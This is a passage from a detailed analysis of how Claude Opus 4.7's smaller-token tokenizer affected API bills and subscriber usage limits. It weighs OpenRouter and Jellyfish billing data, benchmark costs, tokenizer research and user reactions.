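The developer gets less for that smaller increase, because the model works with about a quarter less of the conversation before compaction replaces the details with a summary. AI Beat (2026) reported that Anthropic advises customers to raise their compaction triggers before moving to Opus 4.7. A developer who raises the trigger by 32.5% keeps as much text as before and pays the full 33% more.

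### What the ratio means for subscribers

Subscribers have one usage limit that resets every five hours and others that reset every week. Anthropic says how quickly they use up these limits depends partly on conversation length, the model and the effort level. Cached text seems to count for less than new text, as it does on the API, because Anthropic warns that content counts "in full again" when a user returns after a long break.

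If subscription limits stay fixed and weight tokens roughly as the API prices do, a subscriber can do about 75% as much work as before (1 ÷ 1.325). An allowance that used to last three hours of steady work would run out after about two and a quarter hours, and a weekly allowance that lasted five working days would run out during the fourth.

This assumes that the subscriber spreads the work over many similar sessions. The loss is smaller in a single long session, because later turns use more of the allowance. An allowance just large enough for all 80 turns of Ray's session on Opus 4.6 would last for about 65 turns on Opus 4.7, or 19% fewer.

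Anthropic could also count each Opus 4.7 token for less than an Opus 4.6 token, or raise the limits, as it later did. To make up for losing 25% of the work, the limits would have to rise by 32.5%, not 25%, and by more if the model also reasons for longer.

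## What billing records show

Ray's coding session, with identical messages and replies, would cost 33% more on Opus 4.7. Two companies with access to real customers' usage records found smaller increases. OpenRouter, which resells access to many AI models, measured rises of about 12% to 27% for all but the shortest prompts. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, estimated an average rise of 17% for Claude Code users. Both companies studied people who changed models, so their figures include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

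### OpenRouter's million requests

OpenRouter records two token counts for every request. Anthropic supplies the first, which determines the bill. OpenRouter calculates the second by counting every four ordinary characters as one token and each character outside the basic English set, such as a Chinese character or an emoji, as one token. The second count is therefore the same for the same text on both models, so it can be used to measure how much text a customer sent.

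The comparison covers customers whose most-requested model was Opus 4.6 before the launch and Opus 4.7 after it. It draws on more than a million of their requests, excluding cancelled ones and any with images, audio or other files. OpenRouter grouped the requests by prompt size and calculated the average cost per million constant tokens in each group.

| Prompt size, constant tokens | Rise in Anthropic's count | Change in median reply | Cost per million, Opus 4.6 | Cost per million, Opus 4.7 | Change in cost |
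|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | $14.60 | $14.37 | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 42% | +4% | $6.65 | $8.46 | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 34% | +30% | $3.82 | $4.78 | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 32% | +13% | $2.25 | $2.73 | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 32% | +19% | $1.66 | $1.86 | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | $1.29 | $1.49 | +15.3% |

The rise in Anthropic's count agrees well with the tests on identical text, and OpenRouter saw the same rise in replies as in prompts. Text costs less per token in the bands with longer prompts because more of each prompt comes from the cache and replies are a smaller share of the total.

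For short prompts, the 1.6% fall probably understates what customers saved. The median reply shrank from 302 constant tokens to 114, and output is the most expensive kind of token. A 500-token prompt with the median reply would cost about 1.12 cents on Opus 4.6 and 0.87 cents on Opus 4.7, which is 22% less. But the cost per million constant tokens would stay at about $14, because a shorter reply also leaves fewer tokens to divide the cost by. (OpenRouter doesn't specify whether it counts replies in the divisor. These results are close to its published figures only if it does.)

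The measure is similarly limited for coding work, because it gives the price of a quantity of text, while customers want to know the price of a finished task. The table doesn't show the money a customer saves if Opus 4.7 needs fewer requests to fix a bug, or the extra they pay if it needs more.

The method may also underestimate increases in what users pay. OpenAI doubled its list price with GPT-5.5 and kept the same family of tokenizer, but *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) used the same method and measured rises of only 49% to 92%.

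### Did caching absorb the increase?

OpenRouter says costs rose less than token counts mainly because most of the extra tokens were cached. In its view, the discount on cached tokens means these have "minimal cost impact."

In the analysis's largest band, the average request had 108,559 more Anthropic tokens on Opus 4.7, and 100,410 of them came from the cache. At 50 cents per million, those cached tokens cost 5.0 cents. The other 8,149 cost 4.1 cents at the fresh input price. The cached tokens therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the extra prompt cost, which is hard to reconcile with the analysis's claim that caching absorbed them.

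Cached text was also a large expense across the 2,848 coding-agent runs in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026). Cache writes made up 44% of the bill, cache reads 35%, output 10%, and uncached input about 1%.

Caching can explain a smaller rise only if customers got a larger share of their text from the cache after they switched, because a constant discount doesn't change the percentage increase.

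The average Anthropic token became cheaper. In the largest band, one constant token corresponded to 1.30 Anthropic tokens on Opus 4.6 and 1.73 on Opus 4.7. Dividing the cost of a million constant tokens ($1.29 on Opus 4.6 and $1.49 on Opus 4.7) by those ratios gives the cost of a million Anthropic tokens, which fell 13%, from $0.99 to $0.86. List prices hadn't changed, so if those ratios hold for the average request, customers must have been buying a cheaper mix of tokens. If the bill consisted entirely of fresh input and cache reads, the cached share would only have had to rise from 89% to 92% to produce this drop.

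However, OpenRouter's cache figures don't show a shift of that size. On Opus 4.7, the same million constant tokens take an extra 430,000 Anthropic tokens. If 93% of those come from the cache and the rest are fresh input, they cost about 36 cents, which raises the total from $1.29 to $1.65. That is a 28% increase, but OpenRouter measured 15%. The calculation also doesn't match OpenRouter's measurements in the other bands above 10,000 tokens, where replies are short compared with the prompts.

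| Prompt size, constant tokens | Share of added tokens from the cache | Cost increase this implies | Cost increase measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 9% | 46% | 25% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 64% | 37% | 21% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 77% | 37% | 12% |
| Over 128,000 | 93% | 28% | 15% |

These implied increases are, if anything, too low, because they leave out the longer replies and the higher price of cache writes. The smallest prompts in the table fit OpenRouter's explanation least well. Hardly any of their added tokens came from the cache, so the bill should have risen by more than the number of tokens, which rose 34%, but it rose by 25%.

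The most likely reason for the mismatch is that OpenRouter combined medians with means. Its token ratios and reply lengths are medians, which describe a typical request, while its cache figures and costs are means, which a minority of unusual requests can change substantially. For example, customers who write in Japanese pay for no more tokens than before, so a modest number of them would lower the mean cost increase without changing the median token ratio. Similarly, a few very long replies on Opus 4.6 could have raised its mean cost substantially without affecting the median length. Checking this explanation would require mean token ratios and mean reply lengths, which OpenRouter didn't publish.

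The cost table is more trustworthy than the explanation that comes with it. Customers in this group paid about 12% to 27% more for the same amount of text in prompts above 2,000 tokens. Caching may have helped keep the increase below 32%, especially for prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, where 56% of the added tokens came from the cache. Opus 4.7's lower minimum length for caching might have helped in that range.

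### Jellyfish's estimate for Claude Code

Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* examines the typical weekly spending of 17,331 Claude Code users at 289 companies who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Jellyfish used a statistical model to adjust for differences in the type and amount of work developers did, and found that switching was associated with a 17% higher cost on average. In its later report on the first half of 2026, Jellyfish put the rise at about 15% for heavy users and 21% for light users.

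The increase was smaller for people who used more reasoning. Jellyfish attributes this to the new tokenizer raising the cost of input, which is a smaller share of the bill when there is more reasoning, since reasoning is output. But OpenRouter's records show the same rise in output tokens.

Even if the new tokenizer had not affected output, that would not fully explain why the bill rose by only 17%. Jellyfish reports that output makes up only 16% of the bill, and cache reads and writes about 83%. If everything except output became 32.5% more expensive, the bill would rise by about 27%. For it to rise by 17%, spending on output would also have had to fall by almost two thirds.

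A better explanation would have to involve a change in how the model or its users behaved. Opus 4.7 may have reasoned more briefly for people who had relied on long reasoning before. Heavy users may also run more sessions that reach a fixed compaction limit, which holds down the cost of rereading the conversation. Jellyfish didn't test either possibility.

A more basic uncertainty is that Jellyfish doesn't say how its statistical model measures the amount of work. If the model counts tokens, a developer who does the same work on Opus 4.7 appears to have done about a third more, and adjusting for the amount of work removes much of the increase that Jellyfish was trying to measure. The 17% could therefore be too low. This problem doesn't arise if the model uses a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as completed code changes. Jellyfish also gives no margin of error.

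Jellyfish also reports that the same workload costs 40% more on Opus 4.7. The 17% figure is for spending by people who were free to work differently. Jellyfish cautioned that the heaviest users, who had been spending around $90 on AI for each pull request (a proposed set of code changes), may have passed $125. That would be a rise of at least 39%, which is close to the figure for the same workload. With the 15% rise Jellyfish found for heavy users, the new cost would be about $104.

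Jellyfish's records show that the mix of tokens changed. The volumes of all four kinds of token moved together from early March into April. Around late April, cache reads diverged from the rest. They ended 49% above their early March level, while fresh input ended 29% below. The tokenizer acts on all four kinds, so it cannot have caused that split. Jellyfish suspects that developers were giving their agents more background material and running them in loops that reread the same code.

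This is better evidence of a growing cached share than OpenRouter's figures are, although the customers are different. More rereading lowers the average cost of a token, which would make OpenRouter's increase look smaller, but it adds to a developer's weekly bill, which would make Jellyfish's increase look larger.

### What else changed at the switch

Neither company reports a comparison group, such as customers who stayed on Opus 4.6 during the same weeks, so the measured increase combines the tokenizer's effect with the effects of several other changes. The table shows whether each of these changes would probably raise or lower the measured increase.

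| Change | OpenRouter's cost per unit of text | Jellyfish's weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher default effort in Claude Code | Up, for customers using Claude Code | Up |
| Fewer tool calls and subagents | Little effect | Down |
| Caching bug in Claude Code before the launch | Down, for customers using Claude Code | Down |
| Instruction to be brief, 16 to 20 April | Down, for customers using Claude Code | Down |
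| More rereading from the cache | Down | Up |
| Harder or longer tasks | Unclear | Up, unless the adjustment removes it |
| General growth in AI use | Little effect | Up, unless the adjustment removes it |
| Dissatisfied users returning to Opus 4.6 | Down | Down |

The default effort level probably raised Jellyfish's figure more than anything else did. Most users had left Opus 4.6 at its medium default in March, according to Anthropic, so many developers in the study probably moved up to xhigh without choosing to.

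*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives an idea of how much a default setting can change a bill. It compares two versions of Claude Code, released a year apart, on the same 45 tasks with the same model, Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5. With the older version, which leaves extended reasoning off by default, the model solved nearly as many tasks, but its median output was 24% as large and each attempt cost 44% as much. Going from no extended reasoning to some is surely a bigger step than going from high to xhigh, so this difference is more an upper limit than an estimate for April.

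Defaults matter less for OpenRouter, where many customers presumably use other software and the API default stayed at high. Some of them had relied on capping Opus 4.6's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, but OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Opus 4.7 ignores the cap and adjusts the amount of reasoning automatically. That would raise costs for customers who had set a low cap and might lower them for those who had set a high one.

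Anthropic told Claude Code users that Opus 4.7 would start fewer subagents by default. A subagent is a helper that the model assigns part of a task, and its separate conversation is also billed. Fewer subagents and tool calls lower a weekly bill, but the saving would barely show up in OpenRouter's figures because they measure cost per unit of text.

People may also have given the new model different work. Anthropic promoted Opus 4.7 for the hardest coding jobs, the kind that used to need close supervision, and advised users to describe the whole task in the first message and interrupt less. Developers who followed this advice would have had longer conversations, and OpenRouter's bands can hide the added cost. Suppose a customer's average prompt grows from 40,000 constant tokens to 60,000. By OpenRouter's averages, the price per million drops from $2.25 to $1.86 because the prompt has moved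 into a cheaper band, but the cost of the request rises 24%, from 9.0 cents to 11.2 cents.

General growth in spending is a serious problem for any study of weekly spending in this period. At the median company in Jellyfish's data, the typical user's monthly cost rose from $5 to $81 in the ten months to May 2026, or about 32% a month on average. The 17% effect is small by comparison, and if the statistical model removed only part of the trend, some of that 17% would have nothing to do with Opus 4.7.

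Self-selection probably makes the measured increase in spending too small. OpenRouter counted only customers who made Opus 4.7 their main model, which leaves out anyone who tried it for a day, disliked the bill and went back to Opus 4.6. The people with the steepest increases had the most reason to do that. Jellyfish's sample of people who switched has the same weakness, though it may be milder if some employers chose the model for their staff. People with demanding work and generous budgets may also have been the keenest to switch, which would make the measured increase too large.

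Nobody can add these influences up from the published figures. Jellyfish's estimate was about half of the 33% for an unchanged session, even though the higher effort level and the general growth in use should both have raised it. Unless the adjustment removed part of the tokenizer's effect, either developers' text expanded less than Ray's samples did, or fewer requests and shorter replies saved a substantial amount.

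### Smaller and less direct records

An individual developer's costs can be far from the average. In *Opus 4.7 vs. 4.6 after 3 days of real coding*, the developer agentseal reported from logs that a call cost 18.5 cents on Opus 4.7 against 11.2 cents on Opus 4.6, a rise of 65%. Agentseal attributed the increase to output, which more than doubled from 372 tokens a call to about 800.

At list price, though, the additional output accounts for only 1.1 cents of the 7.3-cent difference. If the rest of the old bill grew by Ray's ratio of 1.325, that would add another 3.3 cents. The remaining 2.9 cents must have come from something else, perhaps longer conversations or more text written to the cache. The two sets of calls came from different work, so this comparison is much weaker than either of the large studies.

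Anthropic's estimate of what companies spend on Claude Code more than doubled at almost the same time as the launch. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* page used to give an average of $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12. The page now gives about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% below $30. Briefs.co dated the revision to 15 April 2026 and quoted an Anthropic spokesperson: "There was no pricing or product change".

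The tokenizer is a poor explanation for this change, despite the timing. The old page gave its monthly figure for Sonnet 4, a cheaper and much older model, and developers had since begun giving their agents far longer tasks. If the date is right, Anthropic also published the new average a day before customers could use Opus 4.7, so the average could not have included their spending on it.

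## What users get for the extra tokens

The same amount of text costs more on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.6, but a job can still cost less if the new model needs less text to do it. Suppose a page of output takes 600 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 795 on Opus 4.7, a token ratio of 1.325. The page costs 1.5 cents on the old model and about 2 cents on the new one, an increase of about a third. If Opus 4.6 writes ten pages to fix a bug, including a false start, and Opus 4.7 needs only six, the fix costs 15 cents on Opus 4.6 and 11.9 cents on Opus 4.7, about a fifth less. The two models would cost the same if Opus 4.7 needed about seven and a half pages.

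Customers also pay for failed attempts, so the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If attempts become 33% more expensive, the customer breaks even when the success rate rises from 60% to 80%.

In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) argue that cost per task matters more than cost per token. They then call the tokenizer an implicit price increase of 35%. That figure is the top of Anthropic's range for the increase in tokens for the same text, and the cost of the same task may change by a different amount.

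### Anthropic's case

At launch, Anthropic said the new tokenizer "improves how the model processes text", but gave no measurements for this claim. It also said that token use had improved at every effort level on an internal coding evaluation, and published a chart of each model's score against the tokens it used. Those token counts already include the tokenizer's effect, so where the two models used the same number of tokens, Opus 4.7 was probably handling about a quarter less text.

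"Improved" could mean either fewer tokens or a higher score for the same number. Token use is also an imperfect guide to cost, because one output token costs as much as 50 tokens read from the cache. A model that rereads less and reasons more could use fewer tokens overall and still run up a larger bill.

Anthropic cautions under the chart that the model works alone from a single user prompt in this evaluation, so the results may not represent interactive coding. This limitation is substantial because Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect extra reasoning after each of their messages. A developer who works in 80 short exchanges can pay for that extra reasoning 80 times, instead of once for a single complete brief. The evaluation therefore probably shows Opus 4.7 at its most economical.

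The announcement also quotes 28 early customers. Most of them describe better results, such as the coding company Cursor, whose own benchmark went from 58% on Opus 4.6 to over 70%. Only a few mention efficiency:

- Notion reported a 14% improvement on complex workflows with fewer tokens and a third of the tool errors.
- Replit reported the same quality at lower cost on tasks such as analysing logs and finding bugs.
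- Hex found that Opus 4.7 at low effort was roughly equivalent to Opus 4.6 at medium.

Anthropic chose these quotations, and none of the three gives a cost in dollars. Hex's finding still suggests that customers could keep their old quality and save money by lowering the effort level one step. *Model Migration Guide*, a set of instructions for coding agents that update software to newer Claude models, suggests the same step for cost-sensitive work but warns that it may reduce the model's intelligence. Claude Code's new default instead raised the effort level.

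For agents, the guide's main remedy is a task budget, a token allowance for the whole job with a running countdown shown to the model. The budget is only advisory, and setting it too low may make the model's work less thorough.

### Two independent benchmarks

A benchmark gives both models the same tasks, which removes the changes in workload that complicate billing records. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran both models at max effort on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests that includes coding, science and office work. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which the models had to fix using only a command line. Opus 4.7 scored higher on both benchmarks but was cheaper on only one of them.

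| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, index score | 53 | 57 | +4 points |
| Artificial Analysis, output tokens | 157 million | 102 million | −35% |
| Artificial Analysis, cost of the whole index | $4,970 | $4,406 | −11% |
| Vals AI, tasks solved | 78.2% | 82.0% | +3.8 points |
| Vals AI, cost per attempt | $1.22 | $2.42 | +98% |
| Vals AI, cost per solved task | $1.56 | $2.95 | +89% |

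The four-point gain on the index is well outside Artificial Analysis' margin of one point. On its test of professional tasks, Opus 4.7 gained 134 points on the Elo scale (a rating system from chess), so it should win about 68% of direct comparisons with Opus 4.6. It also gave far fewer false answers to factual questions because it declined to answer more often, while the share it got right did not change.

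The saving on the index came entirely from output, which at list price cost about $3,925 on Opus 4.6 and $2,550 on Opus 4.7. The rest of each total was input, which rose 78%, from about $1,045 to $1,856. The tokenizer alone would not normally raise input cost that much, so Opus 4.7 probably also took more steps on some tests and reread more text. Artificial Analysis charged all input at the full price. With a cache discount on all of it, the saving could have been as large as 32%.

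Output made up 79% of the Opus 4.6 bill on the index, but only 16% of the bill for the Claude Code users in Jellyfish's records. If those users' output fell by 35% and everything else grew by 32.5%, they would pay about 22% more. The increase would be slightly smaller in practice because shorter replies also make later turns cheaper. The model can therefore cost less on hard questions that need long reasoning but more in a coding session.

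The 11% saving also depends on how much Opus 4.6 reasons. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that an earlier run of Opus 4.6 used about 58 million output tokens and cost $2,486. Subtracting the cost of the output leaves $1,036 for input, almost the same as in the April figures, so the model was probably answering the same questions at a lower effort level. Opus 4.7 at max effort costs 77% more than that earlier run. Anthropic says that max effort makes models more prone to overthinking and that Opus 4.7 overthinks less than Opus 4.6. Much of the saving may therefore exist only at max effort, which Anthropic advises against for everyday coding.

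On the Vals AI benchmark, the tokenizer cannot account for most of the cost increase. Multiplying $1.22 by 1.325 gives $1.62, which leaves 80 cents of the $2.42 unexplained. Opus 4.7 may have reasoned for longer, taken more steps or made less use of the cache, but the leaderboard doesn't list its token count, so we can't tell which. The leaderboard doesn't list effort levels either, but Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking)* lists max for the older model. If Opus 4.7 ran at a lower level, it should have cost less.

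Opus 4.7 cost twice as much and solved 410 tasks instead of 391. The whole test cost about $600 more, or $32 for each additional solution. More than half of the gain came from the 45 tasks rated as taking a person more than an hour, where successes rose from 19 to 29. Both models solved 90% of the 194 tasks rated at under 15 minutes, so a customer with mostly small fixes would have gained almost nothing on this test.

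These costs don't apply directly to Claude Code. Vals AI also tested the later Opus 4.8 with two kinds of agent software. Each attempt cost $1.92 with the basic command-line agent and $0.67 in Claude Code, which solved slightly fewer tasks. The agent software can evidently affect the bill more than the tokenizer does.

Smaller tests give intermediate or unfavourable results. In *Opus 4.7 dominates agentic benchmark, 15% more expensive than Opus 4.6*, skysniper attributed the higher cost per task to more tool calls. Kan and colleagues instead saw fewer tool calls and more reasoning, which they generally disliked. Their engineers were raising the effort level so that the model would gather enough context before acting, which uses up some of the tokens the model was supposed to save. Overall, they considered Opus 4.7 a small improvement.

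### Tunguz's sawtooth

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz expects a repeating cycle in which each gain in precision raises costs and later gains in efficiency lower them again. Opus 4.5 had made the smarter model cheaper to use. It cost 67% more per token than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model but used 76% fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 on Sonnet cost about 40 cents on Opus. Tunguz sees Opus 4.7 as the next stage, in which the smarter model became more expensive.

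Tunguz's table doesn't establish the pattern, because it compares different measures. The 47% increase for Opus 4.7 is Ray's token ratio for one sample of technical text, while the reductions of 25% to 76% for other models are meant to describe the tokens needed to finish a task. Vals AI's results are better evidence because they cover five Opus models on the same 500 tasks, with the same agent software and the same list prices for input and output.

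| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | $1.05 | $1.37 |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | $1.22 | $1.56 |
| Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | $2.42 | $2.95 |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | $1.92 | $2.17 |
| Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $1.33 |

Costs rose and then fell. According to the unofficial reconstruction, Opus 4.8 has the same vocabulary as Opus 4.7, yet each attempt cost 21% less. At least 50 cents of the $2.42 an attempt cost on Opus 4.7 was therefore avoidable without going back to larger tokens. Opus 5 solved far more tasks than Opus 4.5, at a lower cost per solved task.

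The sawtooth pattern is less clear elsewhere. In a follow-up, Tunguz (2026) reported that running the Artificial Analysis index on Opus 4.8 cost $4,685, slightly more than the April figure for Opus 4.7, though Opus 4.8 also scored higher, at around 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same for $3,357. Opus 5.5 fits the pattern better. Anthropic estimates that it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Its list prices are only 20% lower, so the rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or paying less for cached ones.

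Tunguz concludes that both phases of the cycle mean generating more tokens, which contradicts the reductions in the table. Jellyfish made the argument easier to defend by restating it as a prediction that the industry as a whole will consume more tokens. Total consumption can grow even if each task takes fewer tokens, because people give cheaper models more work.

### How smaller tokens might help

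Tunguz also suggests that the tokenizer produces more tokens because smaller pieces make the model attend more closely to each word and so follow instructions more precisely. Abhishek Ray tested instruction following directly on 20 prompts. Opus 4.6 passed 17 and Opus 4.7 passed 18, with one run each.

A difference of one prompt is no evidence of an improvement. If both models had a true pass rate of about 87%, chance alone would often make their scores on 20 prompts differ by two or more. Reliably detecting a rise from 85% to 90% would take nearly 700 prompts for each model.

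Artificial Analysis found a gain of 5.5 percentage points on IFBench, a larger test of instruction following. That makes it more likely that instruction following improved, but it doesn't link the improvement to the tokenizer. *Model Migration Guide* describes Opus 4.7 as more literal, "particularly at lower effort levels". The tokenizer is the same at every level, so the model's training is probably at least part of the reason.

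There are still good reasons to think smaller tokens help with some tasks. The integer that stands for a whole word contains no information about the word's letters, so the model has to learn the spelling from other examples. If "hello" is split into "h" and "ello", the first letter has its own token. This could help when the model has to count letters, reverse a string or copy an exact format.

Shorter tokens might help with rare names in code for another reason. The model has few chances to learn how to use a long token that hardly ever appears in the training data, but shorter tokens appear in many different names, so the model sees each one more often.

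Research supports these benefits mainly for work with individual characters. In *ByT5* (2021), Xue, Barua, Constant and colleagues showed that models that process raw bytes handled misspelled text better and did better on tasks involving spelling and pronunciation, but needed much longer sequences. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu, Ahia and colleagues changed only how the input to existing models was split. Splitting text into single characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%. Across 20 general benchmarks, though, the models kept at most about 91% of their normal performance with character-level input, which they had not been trained on.

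In the same experiments, grouping digits from the right, so that the groups matched thousands and millions, improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%. This probably has little to do with Opus 4.7. Digits take as many tokens as before, so any arithmetic benefit would have to come from grouping them differently.

Studies of vocabulary size give Anthropic's choice less support. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and found that larger models should have larger vocabularies. They estimated that Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, should have had at least 216,000. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that a larger input vocabulary consistently improved a model's training results. If the unofficial reconstruction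 is roughly right, Anthropic gave one of the largest models in use a smaller vocabulary than before.

Smaller tokens also require more computation. With 32.5% more tokens, most of the model's computation on a text grows in proportion. Attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length in tokens, or by about 76%. A smaller vocabulary reduces computation slightly at the end of each pass, where the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Generating more tokens also takes longer because it requires more passes. On the Vals AI test, Opus 4.7 took 26% more time per task than Opus 4.6, though longer reasoning could also have caused that.

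The model does more computation for each word it reads or writes, which might be useful. But effort levels already let customers buy more computation when a task needs it, whereas the tokenizer adds it to every English sentence.

### Separating the tokenizer from the training

None of the comparisons between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 isolates the tokenizer's effect, because Anthropic changed much else too. Artificial Analysis lists Opus 4.7's knowledge cutoff as January 2026, only weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, so Opus 4.7 presumably learned from newer data. Anthropic also experimented during training with reducing its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and changed how it reasons and uses tools.

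Some of the most impressive gains clearly have causes other than the tokenizer. The security company XBOW reported that scores on its visual acuity test rose from 54.5% to 98.5%. The higher image resolution explains that far better than a change in how the model splits text.

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would need to train two models with the same design, documents and later training, one using the old vocabulary and the other the new one. They would also have to choose whether to hold the amount of text or the amount of computing equal. If both models train on the same text, the one with smaller tokens processes about a third more tokens and uses more computing, which could improve it regardless of how the text is split. If both use the same amount of computing, the one with smaller tokens trains on at least a quarter less text. Researchers would need to run both versions,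 repeat them from different random starting points to measure the effect of chance, and compare the cost per solved task.

The experiment doesn't require a model as large as Opus. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one, comparing 8-billion-parameter models that had the same vocabulary size and training computation and differed only in how the tokenizer learned its pieces. The new tokenizer could join several words into one token, so it needed up to 33% fewer tokens for the same text. The model trained with it scored 4 percentage points higher on average across 30 tasks and needed 27% less computing to run.

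In that experiment, models with larger tokens needed less compute and performed better, the opposite of what Anthropic reports for its own change. Both results can be true because Liu and colleagues kept the vocabulary at 200,000 pieces and didn't test long coding sessions, where exact names and formatting matter more. Anthropic could settle the question with a similar comparison of its two tokenizers, but it has not published one.

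## How developers, subscribers and resellers reacted

Many customers saw the change as a hidden price rise, even though the list price stayed the same. On Bluesky, Willison called it "actually a pretty big price bump". The developer Mario Zechner counted 33% more tokens and wrote of "one chonky API revenue increase", as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer Made Your Bill 12–27% Bigger*. In *Measuring Claude 4.7's tokenizer costs*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News the day after the launch, one user called the change a "backdoor way of raising prices", like an ice cream company shrinking the box. Another recalled sweet sellers in Kolkata who shrank their sweets after the pandemic because customers wouldn't accept higher prices.

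Anthropic did disclose the change in its launch announcement, where it gave a range and told customers to measure the effect on their own traffic. But the range was too low for much English text. Anthropic also barely explained why it had changed the tokenizer, which is a fairer complaint than secrecy. In a later Hacker News thread, one user said this "rugpull" was a reason to reconsider a Claude subscription. Another replied that there might be good technical reasons for the change, but customers couldn't know unless Anthropic explained them.

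Someone replying to Willison on Bluesky accused Anthropic of not mentioning a threefold price rise for images. This complaint has some merit too. Anthropic had announced the higher image resolution, but its migration advice listed only two changes that affect token usage, the tokenizer and longer reasoning. A customer who read only that advice could have missed the extra cost of large images.

One defence in the Hacker News thread was that the change was no "money grab", because the extra tokens also cost Anthropic more to process.

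People with a grievance are more likely to post, so these threads can't show how common a problem was. But a few of the reports are detailed enough to check against the tokenizer's known effect.

### Developers who pay by the token

In the Hacker News thread *Anonymous request-token comparisons from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7*, a developer at the coding site Playcode wrote that a $10,000 bill would become $13,500. The increase is exactly 35%, the top of Anthropic's range, so the figure was probably a forecast rather than an actual bill. The developer saw no replacement for Opus. Playcode had tried GLM 5.1, a cheaper Chinese model, but found that it couldn't handle images, had too little usable context and wrote poorly.

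Most of these complaints date from the first four days, before anyone had a full month's bill for Opus 4.7. People were reacting to token ratios, and one founder called a 45% increase "brutal". Jellyfish later estimated an average rise of 17% for Claude Code users.

Whether a 17% rise matters depends on what the customer compares it with. One commenter argued that a developer's time costs far more than the tokens, so employers should care mainly about how well the model works. Jellyfish found a typical monthly cost of $81 in May, and a 17% rise would add about $14, which is trivial next to a salary. The founder was building a product on the model and had to recover the cost from customers, so the same percentage increase could remove much of the profit.

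Another commenter said that about two weeks before the launch, some of their company's Opus 4.6 requests used more tokens than the counting service predicted. The company concluded that Anthropic was secretly testing Opus 4.7 on them. This is one company's inference, but if it is correct, a few customers paid for the new tokenizer before Anthropic announced it.

### Subscribers and their limits

Subscribers see a usage meter instead of a bill, and some reported that it filled much faster than before. A user called hgoel, on one of Anthropic's Max plans, reached the five-hour limit within two hours. Each exchange seemed to take about 5% of the limit, up from 1% or 2%. Another user hit the daily limit after about four prompts while working on a web page with fewer than 300 lines of code.

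The tokenizer alone can't explain hgoel's figures, which imply that each exchange used 2.5 to 5 times as much of the limit. Even at the ratio of 1.47 for technical English, other factors must have increased usage at least 1.7-fold. hgoel was using xhigh effort, the new default. Anthropic also had a bug in how it adjusted subscription limits for long-context requests on Opus 4.7. It had fixed the bug and reset the five-hour and weekly limits by 17 April, so some of the earliest complaints may have been due to the bug.

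Other subscribers had no trouble. One ran five Opus 4.7 agents in parallel for ten hours and used 28% of a week's allowance. The agents ran at high effort, one level below the default, and compacted their conversations when the context window was 35% full. Both settings save tokens, though the two users were doing different work and may have had different plans.

Anthropic raised the limits for all subscribers. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, announced the increase on X, saying it was "to make up for the increased token usage". Hacker News users were linking to his post by 17 April, the day after the launch. Cherny was replying to a warning that the default effort level had gone from medium to xhigh, and he did not mention the tokenizer. The increase may have covered both changes, but he did not say how large it was. Offsetting the tokenizer alone would have required raising the limits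 by about a third.

Cherny also told people who were "not seeing the increase" to check that they were using Opus 4.7 in the latest Claude Code. If he meant an increase in the limits, Anthropic may have tied it to the new model, perhaps by counting each of the model's tokens less toward those limits.

One commenter cited an attempt to reverse-engineer subscribers' usage limits, which found that cached text didn't count towards them. The new tokenizer would still affect subscribers, because the token count of everything else would rise with the token ratio.

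On 6 May, Anthropic announced two larger changes in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, and stopped reducing limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic linked the increases to new computing capacity, including more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre, and did not present them as compensation for the tokenizer.

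The other change was to the weekly limits. According to the software company MindStudio, Anthropic had raised them temporarily by 50% and planned to replace that with a 25% increase on 14 September. If the earlier limits are the baseline and text grows by Ray's ratio of 1.325, the changes work out as follows:

| Limit | Work possible compared with Opus 4.6 before the launch |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% |
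| Five-hour limit doubled | 151% |
| Weekly limit raised 50% | 113% |
| Weekly limit raised 25% | 94% |

These figures leave out longer reasoning and Cherny's increase, whose size is unknown. Even with the 25% increase in the weekly limit, a heavy user who regularly hit that limit would have been slightly worse off than before Opus 4.7.

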